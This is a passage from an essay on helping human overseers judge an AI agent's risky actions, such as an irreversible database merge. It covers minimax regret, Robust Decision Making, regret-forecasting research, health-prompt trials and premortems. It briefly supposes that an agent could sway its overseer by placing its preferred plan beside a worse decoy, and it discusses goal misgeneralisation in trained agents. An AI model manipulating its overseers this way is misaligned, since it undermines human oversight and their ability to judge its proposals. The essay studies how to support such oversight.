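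2. **Run the model.** The computer tries each plan in a large number of plausible futures and records how it performs. Analysts can then calculate a plan's regret in each future by comparing it with the plan that did best there.

3. **Find the weak points.** Statistical software searches the results for a few conditions that most of a plan's bad futures have in common.

4. **Weigh the trade-offs.** The decision-makers consider whether protecting against those conditions is worth the cost. If they think of a better plan, they return to the start and test that too.

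For the merge, an analyst could run "test first" through a thousand futures that differ in the type of fault, the quality of the test and the loss from delay. The regret would be about 430 wherever the test missed a fault, and much lower almost everywhere else. Under minimax regret, the overseer would then cancel the merge. With Robust Decision Making, the analyst would instead look for what the bad futures have in common, and the overseer might decide to test on a full copy of both databases instead of a sample. This is close to what a good list of regrets should do, because the overseer learns, while they can still change the plan, what would make them regret it.

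The method doesn't avoid probabilities entirely. Someone still has to judge whether a missed fault is likely enough to justify a more expensive test, although they make that judgement at the end, about one specific condition. Analysts can also measure robustness in other ways, such as counting the futures in which a plan is good enough, and these measures can rank the same plans differently.

Water planning is a well-known application. Scientia's *Solving Long-Term Wicked Problems*, a profile of Lempert, describes RAND researchers' 2012 work on the Colorado River, which looked 50 years ahead. The US Bureau of Reclamation and the other parties wanted to know which conditions would leave the river unable to meet demand and what they could do about them.

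Climate policy has similar uncertainties, because several dozen groups run climate models and past data can't show which model is best. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies minimax regret to this problem. It averages over uncertain numbers within each model, but assigns no probabilities to the models' competing structures. It then compares 100 regret values for each policy and selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret. As the title indicates, accounting for uncertainty about models favours cutting emissions faster. Using probabilities only where there is some basis for them seems a sensible compromise, and an overseer could do the same.

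AI policy seems to have only proposals so far. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends Robust Decision Making because AI companies' safety policies mostly assume that prevention will work. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests Robust Decision Making as a way for governments to decide which emergency capabilities to pay for first. Neither runs a model. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends the same family of tools, and its author had not seen anyone use them computationally in AI governance.

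### What regret means in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers often use "regret" to mean how much less a learning system earned in total over many decisions than the best single policy in hindsight would have earned.

Suppose an AI system tests all 100 merges it handles, of which 95 are sound and 5 are faulty. It earns 95 × 70 − 5 × 30 = 6,500. Approving every merge would have earned 95 × 100 − 5 × 400 = 7,500, and no other fixed policy does better, so the system's regret is 1,000. The regret table instead compares each decision with the best option for that particular merge, which gives a regret of 30 per merge, or 3,000 in total.

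The running total is useful for judging a system that can learn from its mistakes. Researchers try to design algorithms whose total regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so that the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero. Some algorithms achieve this partly by asking a person for help. A low average is less reassuring for a decision like the merge, where a single mistake can be large and permanent.

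### Training agents to minimise their largest regret

Minimax regret can also guide how developers train AI agents. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses it against goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In the paper's main example, a simulated mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese, a mistake that shows only when the cheese is somewhere else.

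Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training is never perfect and may well stop within 0.01 of the best possible score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce the wrong goal whenever mazes with the cheese away from the corner are this rare.

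Minimax-regret training adds an adversary, a second program that searches for mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary selects more mazes with the cheese away from the corner, so the mouse has to learn the right goal to do well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings worst-case regret within a small margin of its minimum, the agent's average reward on any mix of the same mazes will be within that margin of the best possible.

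Maximin would not give this guarantee. An adversary that minimized the mouse's reward could select mazes in which the mouse can't reach the cheese, and the mouse would learn nothing from them. Those mazes have zero regret, because even a perfect mouse would fail. Savage's objection to maximin therefore also applies to training.

The experiments used three simple grid worlds. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal unless about 10% of the training levels revealed the difference between the two goals. In the third, about 1% was enough. In the mouse-and-corner world, every version of minimax-regret training tested worked at 1%. The most advanced version worked in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 revealed the difference, but it had an unrealistic advantage because a separate program calculated the best possible score for each level exactly.

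The guarantee also covers only situations the adversary can find or build. When the training levels included no revealing levels, the method worked only if the adversary could create some by editing other levels. The method also requires the reward to be correct in those unusual levels, where a developer is most likely to have specified it badly.

The most informative failure occurred in the world where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Without the exact scores, the adversary estimated the best possible result on a level from the highest score the mouse had achieved there. In the revealing levels, chests were scarce and the mouse rarely did well by chance, so the adversary underestimated both the best possible result and the regret. The more flexible of the two adversaries then did worse than ordinary training. A list of regrets for the merge can go wrong in the same way. If nobody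 has thought of merging a small batch of records first, the list will understate how much the overseer could regret approving the whole merge at once.

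## How well people foresee their regret

To use a list of regrets, an overseer has to predict a feeling, such as how bad they would feel if they learned that the merge they approved was faulty. People are fairly good at predicting which emotion an event will cause, which gives some support to Premise 1, that the important regrets are foreseeable. They are worse at predicting how strong the emotion will be, which is a problem for Premise 2, because it requires foreseen regret to rise and fall with the size of the loss.

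### Why people often expect too much regret

The best-known study is by Gilbert, Morewedge, Risen and Wilson (2004). *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined* (Fernandez-Duque and Landers, 2008) describes how the researchers interviewed subway riders before their train arrived. The riders expected to feel more regret if they missed it narrowly than if they missed it by a wide margin. But people who had actually missed a train narrowly reported no more regret than people who had missed one by a wide margin.

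The researchers found the same thing with a game based on the television show *The Price Is Right*. Players arranged household products by price in two ways and bet on one arrangement. They expected to feel much more regret if the other arrangement turned out to be correct than if both were wrong. Players who lost felt about the same regret in either case.

This seems to happen because people underestimate how easily they will excuse themselves. According to innovations-report's *Regrets, we've really had a few*, riders expected to blame themselves if they narrowly missed a train, but those who did miss one narrowly blamed their circumstances, saying things like "They didn't post the subway maps correctly." Gilbert and others call such defences a "psychological immune system". People mostly don't notice it working, so they leave it out of their predictions.

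These defences may be strongest when nothing can be changed. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) studied photography students choosing which of their prints to keep. Students who could change their minds ended up liking their prints less than students who could not, although students expected this to make no difference. An overseer might therefore come to terms with an irreversible merge more easily than they expect.

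Nick Sevdalis and Nigel Harvey found a less consistent pattern in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* (2007). In their first study, people who had made reasonably high offers in a negotiation unexpectedly failed to get a deal, and regretted it less than they had predicted. The Association for Psychological Science's *Regrettably, Humans Mispredict Their Emotions After Decision Making* attributes this to their sensible offers, which fits the idea that people blame themselves less for a justified decision. In the second study, students predicted how they would feel about their coursework marks. The marks were better than expected on average, but the students felt less joy and slightly more regret than they had predicted. Sevdalis and Harvey advise people to discount the regret they anticipate, but their second study gives little support for doing so in every case.

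Fernandez-Duque and Landers found the opposite of Gilbert's result. They suspected that his players had recovered quickly because losers received a small consolation prize and waited three minutes before rating their regret. So they reran the game with 92 students, a $10 prize, no consolation prize and no delay before the rating. Students marked their regret on a 225-millimetre line. Those who experienced a near miss averaged 146, compared with 104 for those who imagined one. When both arrangements were wrong, imagined and felt regret were about the same (69 and 66). In a card game played next, 78% of the students who had experienced a near miss declined to risk their winnings for one more dollar, compared with 33% of those who had imagined one.

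A weakness of this result is that the analysis left out 12 of the 30 students who experienced a near miss. Those 12 doubted that the games were fair or that they would be paid. They also reported much less regret, and including them would lower the average from 146 to about 125.

Fernandez-Duque and Landers note that field studies have consistently found that people overestimate their future regret, while laboratory results vary. People probably overestimate it mainly when they will have time to recover and a good excuse. An overseer would often have both time and an excuse, such as that the agent's plan looked fine and the deadline was that night.

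An excuse reduces the overseer's regret, but the customer records are just as damaged even if the overseer feels fine a week later. Someone who expects to feel terrible about a faulty merge may therefore overestimate their regret but still judge the loss correctly.

### An hour later and years later

A prediction's accuracy also depends on when one checks it. In *Cold Anticipated Regret versus Hot Experienced Regret*, Chun, Park and Thomas (2019) surveyed guests at a restaurant with a dessert buffet, some before lunch and others after. On a seven-point scale, dieters expected regret of 4.32 if they ate dessert, but dieters who had just eaten it reported only 2.50. For other guests, the figures were 2.25 and 1.79. However, the guests surveyed after lunch had all chosen to eat dessert, and they may have been the people least likely to regret it.

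Two studies of smokers avoid this problem. The first surveyed 71 people on a university campus who had just finished a cigarette. Those with a strong intention to quit expected regret of 5.07 about their next cigarette, but felt only 3.08 about the one they had just smoked. The second surveyed about 300 smokers online. Those with a strong intention to quit expected regret of 5.05. Felt regret was 4.15 among those who had smoked within the past hour and 5.03 among those who had last smoked longer ago.

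So the smokers' predictions were too high for the first hour and almost exactly right after that. Chun and colleagues think that regret is "hot" just after the act and provokes a defensive reaction, whereas before the act and long after it people calmly compare the act with their goals. Another possible explanation for the later rise is that smokers who regret a cigarette more wait longer before having another. Few people expect the early dip. Of 151 people asked about unhealthy food, 73% thought regret would be stronger just after eating it than just before, and only 5% thought it would be weaker.

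Gilovich and Medvec proposed that, over the years, people shift from regretting what they did to regretting what they didn't do, and suggested several reasons. People do more to repair a bad action, both by changing their behaviour and by making peace with it. They also come to exaggerate how well a missed opportunity would have gone, and the worries that held them back seem less convincing with time.

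The museum replication by Richardson and Gilovich found the same shift, but no majority for inaction over a lifetime. They suggest this is because many visitors were young and had not had long to regret their inactions. For recent regrets, the original study found a nearly even split, while the replication found a majority for actions.

Designers can take advantage of this pattern when they word a prompt. *Repenting Hyperopia*, a study of consumers' regrets about self-control, found that thinking about short-term regret led people to choose virtue, such as work over pleasure, while thinking about long-term regret led them to choose indulgence. For the merge, "How will you feel tomorrow morning?" would probably bring to mind damaged records, and "How will you feel in five years?" the burden of having kept two databases all that time. A designer who asks only the first question may bias the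 overseer towards doing nothing. It would be better to ask both, or to ask about the period in which most of the gains and losses will occur.

### What people expect to find out

The regret people anticipate also depends on what they expect to learn. In *Consequences of regret aversion* (1996), Zeelenberg and three colleagues found that people favoured the gamble whose result they would hear whichever one they chose. When that was the risky gamble, people who chose the safe one could learn that the risky one would have paid more. If they chose the risky one, they would never hear the result of the safe one.

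Later work extended this to more realistic choices. *Consequences of Regret Aversion 2* (1997) found that expected feedback also affected how people invested and how they bargained over splitting a sum of money, and could lead them to take more risk. Inman and Zeelenberg found a similar effect among consumers, which was larger when switching to another product afterwards would cost more. If that generalises, expected feedback should matter a lot for a merge that nobody can undo.

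In *Regret aversion and the reluctance to exchange lottery tickets*, Van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2011) offered people a bonus for swapping their lottery ticket for another. Many refused, even though the new ticket was just as likely to win. More people agreed when the original ticket was in a sealed envelope, so they would never find out whether the ticket they gave away had won.

The Dutch postcode lottery draws a postcode, and everyone who lives there and bought a ticket wins. Residents who didn't buy one find out that they would have won, and may well see their neighbours celebrate. Zeelenberg and Pieters (2004), in *Consequences of regret aversion in real life*, argued that this makes the lottery more attractive than an ordinary one, where people who don't play never learn whether they would have won. Chun and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that people are more likely to buy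 tickets for lotteries that make them anticipate regret at not winning.

The effect may not last when people repeat a decision. In experiments reported in *Limits on Regret as a Tool for Incentive Design*, Araujo, Imas and Wilson (2024) asked 486 students how much money they would accept instead of a lottery ticket worth $0.61 on average. In the "regret" version, students knew their numbers and would see the draw even if they gave up the ticket. In the standard version, they would learn the result only if they kept it. Students valued the regret version slightly more when they made a single decision. When they could revise their decision over 30 draws, they valued the standard version more at first, but the difference then faded.

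Araujo and colleagues attribute the reversal to curiosity. People have to enter a standard lottery to learn how often it pays, whereas in the regret version they can find out without entering. The effect disappeared when students received new random numbers in each round, and an online version of the experiment showed no difference between the lotteries, although a second run in the laboratory reproduced the original results.

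An overseer who cancels the merge will probably never learn whether it was sound, and so avoids regret. Wanting to avoid regret can lead people to avoid information as well as loss, and it gives an overseer little reason to check the merges they cancelled.

To address this, the company could test a copy of every cancelled merge and tell the overseer the result. The gambling experiments suggest that overseers would then give more weight to the regret they might feel after cancelling. Araujo and colleagues' results suggest that overseers may also cancel more merges at first, because they could learn how reliable the agent is without approving anything.

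Keeping the results secret might not even spare the overseer's feelings. PsyPost's *New psychology research uncovers a hidden source of regret* (2022) describes a study in which people overestimated the option they had given up, and those who received accurate information about it felt less regret. An overseer might likewise overestimate how well a cancelled merge would have gone.

### Can a biased forecast still rank the options?

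Defenders of the design principle can reply that a biased forecast may still put the options in the right order. For example, if overseers overestimate their regret by a factor of two for every outcome, they can still tell which outcome they would regret most.

There is some evidence that people can foresee which outcome they will regret more, even when they misjudge how much. In Fernandez-Duque and Landers's game, people who imagined losing expected more regret from a near miss than from a clear loss. People who actually lost also felt more regret after a near miss, so the predictions had the order right but the size wrong. But Gilbert and colleagues' subway riders expected a difference that the riders who missed their trains did not report. An earlier study by Crawford and colleagues, which Fernandez-Duque and Landers cite, found that people underestimated how much they would regret following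 bad advice and overestimated how much they would regret refusing good advice. These opposite errors can make people wrong about which choice they would regret more. If the same holds for an AI agent's recommendations, an overseer could be too willing to approve the merge.

An overseer who has to weigh regret against money also needs to foresee how strong the regret will be, not just which outcome they would regret most. Suppose the merge has a 95% chance of being sound, so that approving is worth 75 on average and testing 65. The overseer correctly expects to regret a faulty merge most, but expects that regret to be as bad as losing another 400, when it would really be as bad as losing another 100. (We can ignore the milder regret of an unnecessary test.) The overseer subtracts 5% of 400, or 20, from the value of approving, which leaves 55, and so decides to test. With the true figure, the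 overseer would subtract only 5, which leaves 70, and should approve.

The regret attached to an option may also depend partly on how many others are listed beside it. Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues found in *What You See is What You Regret* that highlighting some of the available options increased regret over both actions and inactions, but that highlighting a larger set weakened it.

Most of the studies described here compare one group's predictions with another group's feelings about a single kind of outcome, so they can't show whether an individual ranks their own options correctly. In a better test, each overseer would predict their regret for every option in a long series of practice merges. The researchers would then choose an option at random, reveal how every option would have turned out, and measure the overseer's regret an hour later and again after several months. If the reply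 is right, each overseer should feel more regret about the options they expected to regret more, and those options should also turn out worse.

Without such evidence, a list should probably describe the loss, which the overseer can check, and leave out predictions about the feeling, which may be wrong. For example, an entry could read "If the merge is faulty, nobody can restore the customer records" instead of "You will feel terrible."

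## Trials that ask people to think about future regret

Premise 3 is that listing regrets changes decisions. Most of the evidence comes from health research, because psychologists have hoped that people who think about how much they would regret skipping a test or a vaccine will be less likely to skip it. Large field trials have mostly not found this effect. Laboratory experiments give more support to a different claim, that thinking about regret makes people decide more carefully.

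### Why the correlations are not enough

*Anticipated Regret and Health Behavior* (Brewer, DeFrank and Gilkey, 2016) pooled 81 studies with 45,618 participants. Anticipated regret correlated at 0.50 with people's intentions and 0.29 with their behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People were more likely to act if they expected to regret not acting, and less likely if they expected to regret acting, perhaps because a vaccine might have side effects. Anticipated regret was generally a better predictor of behaviour than people's beliefs about how likely or serious the danger was.

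These correlations could have several causes. Someone who already plans to go for screening will say that they would regret missing it. A conscientious person may both expect more regret and keep more appointments. In 58% of the studies, researchers measured everything at the same time, so they could not tell which came first. Following people over time helps establish the order, but it does not rule out conscientiousness, which could affect both the earlier answer and the later behaviour.

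Asking people about regret might not change their behaviour, even if regret itself does. Someone who would regret missing a screening probably knows that already, and someone who wouldn't can tick "strongly disagree" and forget the question. To find out whether a prompt works, researchers have to give it to some people at random and compare what they do with what everyone else does.

### Early successes

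Some early experiments looked promising. *Increasing organ donation via anticipated regret*, the INORDAR trial's protocol, describes one in which Richard and colleagues asked students to rate how they would feel after unsafe sex. Five months later, these students reported using condoms more.

Sandberg and Conner (2009) sent a questionnaire to women due for cervical screening. Some versions included two extra questions about how much the woman would regret not attending. Among the women who returned the questionnaire, 65% of those asked about regret went for screening, compared with 44% of the others.

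But the women chose whether to return the questionnaire, and the regret questions may have put off those who were least keen to attend. It is safer to count everyone who was sent a questionnaire (an intention-to-treat analysis). By that count, attendance was 26% with the regret questions and 26% without them, compared with 21% among women who received no questionnaire. Getting a questionnaire seems to have helped, but adding the regret questions made no difference to attendance.

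Research on blood donors followed a similar course. Godin and colleagues found in 2008 that donors who received a questionnaire that included regret questions registered at blood drives more often than donors who received no questionnaire, but this comparison did not isolate the effect of the regret questions. When they tested regret questions separately in 2010, the questions made no difference.

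### 60,000 screening invitations

The largest trial is ARTICS, which O'Carroll, Chambers and colleagues (2015) report in *Anticipated regret to increase uptake of colorectal cancer screening (ARTICS)*. Scotland posts a home test for bowel cancer to everyone aged 50 to 74 every two years, and many people never return it. The researchers randomly divided 60,000 people into three groups, all of which received the usual letter announcing the test two weeks in advance. One group received nothing else, a second also received a questionnaire about health beliefs, and a third received the same questionnaire plus two questions about regret. These asked how far people agreed that, if they did not return the test, they would "later feel regret" or later wish they had.

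The return rates were 57.3% with no questionnaire, 56.9% with the ordinary questionnaire and 57.4% with the regret questions. There was no difference by sex, age or level of deprivation either.

O'Carroll and colleagues found a more encouraging result among the third of people who returned their questionnaires. They divided these respondents by how strongly they intended to do the test, counting an average of 6.5 or less on a seven-point scale as a weaker intention.

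| People who returned the questionnaire | With regret questions | Without regret questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger intention | 95.3% of 4,219 | 94.3% of 4,971 |
| Weaker intention | 84.6% of 2,473 | 80.4% of 1,982 |
| Everyone | 91.3% of 6,692 | 90.3% of 6,953 |

Among people with weaker intentions, the return rate was 4.2 points higher with the regret questions than without them. In the most deprived fifth of areas, it was 7.6 points higher. O'Carroll and colleagues conclude that regret prompts could work if more people read them.

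The 4.2-point gap is not a fair comparison of similar people, because the regret questions may have changed which intention group people ended up in. People stated their intention after answering at least one regret question, and 37% of them had a weaker intention, compared with 29% of those not asked about regret. If the question made some fairly keen people answer 6 instead of 7, they would join the weaker group and raise its return rate, even if the question had not persuaded anyone to do the test.

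A better defence of regret prompts is that up to two-thirds of the people in the ARTICS trial may have thrown the questionnaire away unread. The trial tested whether posting regret questions works, not whether thinking about regret does. If the prompt helped only people with weaker intentions who read it, the effect on the whole group would be about half a percentage point, too small for even this trial to detect. But an overseer can also skip a list of prompts, so the same problem could arise in AI oversight. The advance letter alone, a much simpler change, had already done better in an earlier trial of 60,000 Scots, where it raised the return rate from 53.9% to 59.0%.

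### Did regret questions put off organ donors?

The INORDAR trial looks less favorable to regret prompts, although its best-known result is easy to misread. In a small earlier pilot, 21.8% of people who answered regret questions said a month later that they had registered as organ donors, compared with 7.9% of those who answered the same questionnaire without them. For the trial, reported in *Anticipated Regret and Organ Donor Registration* (2017), O'Carroll, Shepherd and colleagues sent packs to 14,509 Scottish adults and checked the national register six months later instead of relying on self-reports. Of these adults, 9,208 were eligible for the analysis and had not already registered.

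Every pack contained a registration form. The four groups differed in what the accompanying questionnaire asked.

| Questionnaire | Registered |
|---|---|
| Personal details and experience of donation only | 6.39% (149 of 2,330) |
| The same, plus feelings about donation and intention to register | 5.27% (119 of 2,257) |
| The same again, plus general attitude, social pressure and sense of control | 5.40% (125 of 2,313) |
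| The same again, plus two questions about regret | 4.51% (104 of 2,308) |

The trial's main comparison is between the top and bottom rows, the only two that differ significantly. O'Carroll and colleagues call the top row the "no questionnaire" group, although these people did receive a short survey. Besides the regret questions, people in the bottom row answered 25 others that the top group didn't, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the regret questions from that of a longer questionnaire.

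Comparing the bottom two rows isolates the effect of the regret questions, because the researchers used neutral filler questions to give both groups questionnaires of the same length. Registration was 0.9 points lower with the regret questions, or 21 fewer people, which could easily be chance. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 2.1 points lower to 0.4 points higher. So INORDAR doesn't show that regret questions put people off, but it makes it unlikely that they helped much.

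The trial also shows that the correlations can be misleading. Among people who answered the regret questions, 50% of those who expected more regret went on to register, compared with 15% of those who expected less. Yet asking the questions did not increase registration.

O'Carroll and colleagues suspected that the longer questionnaires had reminded people of reasons not to donate. Some questions were about whether organ donation was disgusting, or whether doctors might try less hard to save a registered donor. Doherty and colleagues tested this by interviewing 349 people who were not donors. Those who answered the regret questions without the questions about feelings had a stronger intention to donate than those who answered both. But their questionnaire was shorter, which could explain the difference.

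Doyle, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Theory Content, Question-Behavior Effects, or Form of Delivery Effects*, replaced the questions they removed so that the questionnaire stayed the same length. In face-to-face studies with 1,007 people in Ireland, Malaysia, India and the UK, removing the questions about feelings made no difference. In an online study of 616 people in the UK, removing only the questions about negative feelings slightly increased people's intention to donate. The difference disappeared when the researchers combined the two studies, and no version made people more likely to take a donor card or follow a link to the register, so the explanation remains unproven.

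Another possibility is that regret questions make some people feel pushed. Hunkin, Turnbull and Zajac (2020), in *Considering anticipated regret may reduce colorectal cancer screening intentions*, asked 666 Australians the same questions in different orders. People who answered the regret questions first reported a slightly weaker intention to do a bowel-cancer test than people who stated their intention first (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations). This seemed to happen mainly among people high in reactance, the tendency to resist attempts to influence them. An overseer who sees a regret prompt as an attempt to make them cancel the merge might similarly approve it, partly to assert their independence.

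### Telephone calls and an open question

In a smaller trial called TELBRECS, researchers asked the regret questions by telephone. *A pilot randomized controlled trial of telephone intervention* (Chambers, Gracie and colleagues, 2016) describes the trial of 856 women in deprived parts of Scotland who had missed a breast-screening appointment and were due a reminder letter. Attendance was 6.9% among women who got no call, 16.5% after a simple reminder call, 11.3% after a longer call about what made it hard to attend, and 13.1% after a longer call that also asked about regret.

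The clearest result is that a plain reminder worked. The three kinds of call did not differ significantly, so the regret questions had no detectable effect, but the test was weak. According to the University of Stirling's account of the project, only 115 women took part in either kind of longer call, partly because many people thought it was a sales call and hung up.

*Testing autonomous motivation as a mechanism of anticipated regret intervention techniques* (Baldwin, Rochefort and Rothman, 2025) compared two ways of prompting people to anticipate regret. The participants were 263 students at a university in Dallas who had not yet had that season's flu vaccine. One group imagined catching flu that a vaccine would have prevented, and wrote down why they might regret their decision. A second group rated how much they would regret it in circumstances such as missing classes or infecting other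 people. A third group did neither. The following spring, 36% of the first group, 38% of the second and 32% of the third said they had been vaccinated. These differences could easily be due to chance.

However, the students who wrote their own answers became more motivated to get the vaccine for reasons they cared about, such as taking responsibility for their health. Their motivation averaged 3.88 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.53 for the group with no prompt. Rating regret had no clear effect. Baldwin and colleagues estimate that writing about regret raised vaccination by 3.5 percentage points through this extra motivation.

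That indirect effect is much less certain than the effect on motivation. The researchers could randomly assign the prompts but not motivation, and motivated students may differ from others in ways that also make them more likely to get vaccinated. Baldwin and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured factor correlated at only 0.21 with both motivation and vaccination would reduce the estimate to zero. The trial was also smaller than planned, so it could have missed a modest direct effect.

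### The pooled results look better

The meta-analysis *Interventions to Engage Affective Forecasting in Health-Related Decision Making* (Ellis and colleagues, 2018) found more positive results than these disappointing trials. It combined results from 37 publications with 72,020 participants. On average, the interventions changed behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, intentions by 0.19 and anticipated regret by 0.24. An effect of 0.29 is usually called small, but in ARTICS it would have raised the return rate from 57% to about 69%, a difference that a trial of that size would almost certainly have detected.

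The two findings are compatible if prompts work in some settings and not others. Ellis and colleagues included many ways of getting people to think about future feelings, not just a pair of questions in the post. They also measured the effects on regret and intentions immediately after the intervention, and these had disappeared by later follow-ups. Someone who receives a regret question two weeks before a test kit may well have forgotten it by the time the kit arrives. Small studies with disappointing results may also have gone unpublished, which would make the average too high.

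Intentions are easier to change than behaviour. In *The Effect of Anticipated Regret on Flu Vaccination Campaigns*, 55 people who saw a message about regret had a stronger intention to get vaccinated than 55 who did not. But the regret group also happened to include more people vaccinated the year before (12 against 5), and the result does not show whether more of them went on to get vaccinated. In *Regrets?*, O'Carroll and Chambers (2016) reviewed the ARTICS, INORDAR and TELBRECS trials and reported that the regret prompts had not significantly increased the behaviour they were meant to encourage in any of them.

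The short-lived effects matter less for the database merge than for screening. The overseer reads the list and decides within minutes, so a prompt that works for only ten minutes might be enough. But the overseer doesn't know which choice is right, whereas most people who fail to return a bowel test have little doubt that screening is a good idea; they forget, or they find the test disgusting. A health trial can therefore count every extra returned kit as a success, but extra cancelled merges may be harmful.

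### Telling patients how many others had regrets

A decision aid can also report how often other people regretted a choice. Decision aids for patients are leaflets or programs that explain treatment options, usually when no option is clearly best on medical grounds. In *Anticipated regret in shared decision-making*, Speck, Neuman and colleagues (2016) tested one about early breast cancer. Patients can choose between lumpectomy, which removes the tumour and is followed by radiation, and mastectomy, which removes the whole breast. Average survival is the same with both. Over ten years, the cancer returns in the same area in about 10 of 100 women after lumpectomy and 8 of 100 after mastectomy.

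The researchers gave 184 healthy women, with an average age of 22, either a standard decision aid or one with added information about regret. The women then imagined having to choose a treatment. Of those given the standard aid, 77% chose lumpectomy, compared with 91% of those given the regret information. The share who said regret played a part in their decision rose from 65% to 78%.

This is a large change for a few sentences to produce, although none of the women actually faced the choice. It may or may not be an improvement, depending on whether the sentences informed the women or nudged them towards one option while leaving both available.

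There is a good argument that regret rates are information. A patient can't easily imagine life after an operation, and women who have had the operation know more about what that life is like. Many patients who regret a treatment say nobody told them enough about the alternatives or side effects. A leaflet that gives the chance of the cancer returning but not how earlier patients felt afterwards arguably omits something new patients would want to know.

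But this leaflet looks more like a nudge. One sentence said that 24.1% of women regretted having a mastectomy. The other study that Speck and colleagues cite found 11.4%, and a patient can't use either figure to compare the operations without a matching one for lumpectomy. The leaflet also described a woman who can't cope with losing her breast and then learns that someone with a similar cancer kept hers and stayed healthy. A balanced leaflet would have included a woman who chose lumpectomy, had the cancer return and wished she had chosen mastectomy. The sentences were one-sided in favor of lumpectomy, and the women moved toward it.

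Even a balanced pair of regret rates would need careful reading. The women who regretted a mastectomy had chosen it for their own reasons, or on a doctor's advice, and a new patient may not resemble them. Regret rates also depend on what people find out afterwards. If a decision aid showed the overseer that 20% of colleagues regretted approving merges and 2% regretted cancelling them, the difference might arise only because nobody tested the cancelled merges.

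A better experiment would first measure how much each patient cares about keeping her breast and how much she fears the cancer returning. If regret information helps patients choose well, it should bring their choices more in line with these priorities, which would mean moving some of them towards mastectomy. Speck and colleagues measured only which operation the women chose, and expected them to move towards the less regretted one.

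### Does thinking about regret make people more careful?

An experiment can also measure how people decide instead of what they choose. In *Regret aversion and decision process quality*, Reb (2008) ran five experiments that first led some participants to think about the regret they might feel. These participants took significantly longer to decide in all five experiments, and also gathered significantly more information in three.

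This supports a version of Premise 3 that the field trials hardly tested. An overseer who thinks about regret might spend another ten minutes on the agent's plan and notice that it matches customers by name alone, and so would treat two customers named Maria Silva as one. The list would then have improved the decision even though that fault wasn't on it.

However, more time and information are worth having only up to a point. If the merge is very likely to be sound, the average benefit of running the test is too small to justify the effort. Rereading the plan takes much less effort. A designer would want a prompt that leads people to do the easier checks first, and Reb's measures can't show whether people stop checking at the right point.

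The decoy effect is a more direct test of decision quality, because adding a clearly inferior third option gives people no good reason to change their minds about the other two. Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013), in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, confirmed an earlier finding that having to justify a choice to others does not reduce the effect, and found that thinking about regret removes it. The regret result held in two experiments, with 62 and 242 people. The larger one included a prediction task as well as a choice based on personal taste.

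Asking overseers to think about future regret could help if an agent makes its preferred merge plan look good by presenting it beside a slower and riskier version that nobody would choose. An overseer who has just thought about regret may be less influenced by the comparison.

Thinking about regret doesn't remove every such influence, though. Connolly and Reb found that it weakened effects people consider unreasonable on reflection, such as the decoy effect. But it strengthened people's tendency to choose whichever option is best on the most important attribute, which they consider a good reason. So thinking about regret seems to make people rely more on whatever they already regard as a sound justification. If an overseer believes that nobody can be blamed for cancelling, a regret prompt could strengthen that belief.

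### A prompt worth testing

The evidence favours asking the overseer a question at the moment of decision over sending a general warning beforehand. It should probably be an open question, since the students in the flu trial responded more to writing their own reasons than to rating their regret. It should also concern something the overseer can still check, because extra care is useful only if it can change the decision. For the merge, the software could ask two questions:

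- If you approve this merge and it turns out to be faulty, what will you wish you had checked?
- If you cancel it and it turns out to have been sound, what will you wish you had known?

Neither question asks overseers to predict how bad they would feel, because people often predict this poorly. The second question makes the prompt two-sided and may reduce the impression that it is designed to get a particular answer. The answers should be for the overseer's own use, at least at first, because the decoy experiments suggest that the benefit disappears when people write for an audience.

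A fair trial would compare this prompt with an equally long one that doesn't mention regret, such as a request to read the plan again and note anything unclear. In TELBRECS, the calls about regret would have looked like a success if the trial hadn't included a group that got a simple reminder call. Researchers should show overseers both sound and faulty merges and count how many of each they approve. If the plain request works just as well, designers can leave out the mention of regret.

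## Premortems: explaining a failure before it happens

A regret prompt asks the overseer what they would wish they had checked if the merge turned out to be faulty. In a premortem, people instead assume that the plan has already failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein presented the exercise in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) as a way to bring out doubts that people usually keep to themselves while planning a project. Nuclear sites, hospitals and software designers have since adopted it. The few experiments on it are mostly small and measure quite different things.

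### Klein's procedure

A team holds the premortem after it has heard the plan and before it starts work. Klein's steps would look like this for the merge:

1. **Brief the team.** The overseer, a database engineer and someone from customer service read what the agent intends to do tonight.

2. **Announce the failure.** The leader tells everyone that the project has failed spectacularly: "It is next Monday. The merge ran, and it was a disaster."

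3. **Write alone.** For a few minutes, each person writes down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally be too polite to mention. The engineer writes that the backup was a month old. The person from customer service writes that nobody warned the call centre.

4. **Read the reasons out.** Each person reads one reason from their list, starting with the project manager (here, the overseer), and they go round until they have recorded them all.

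5. **Strengthen the plan.** The project manager goes through the list afterwards and looks for improvements, such as making a new backup before the agent starts.

EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 guide from contractors at US Department of Energy sites, recommends imagining a failure so bad that former colleagues avoid each other's eyes in the street. Nobody talks during the writing, which can last 20 minutes, so the loudest person can't steer everyone else. Inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project, also helps.

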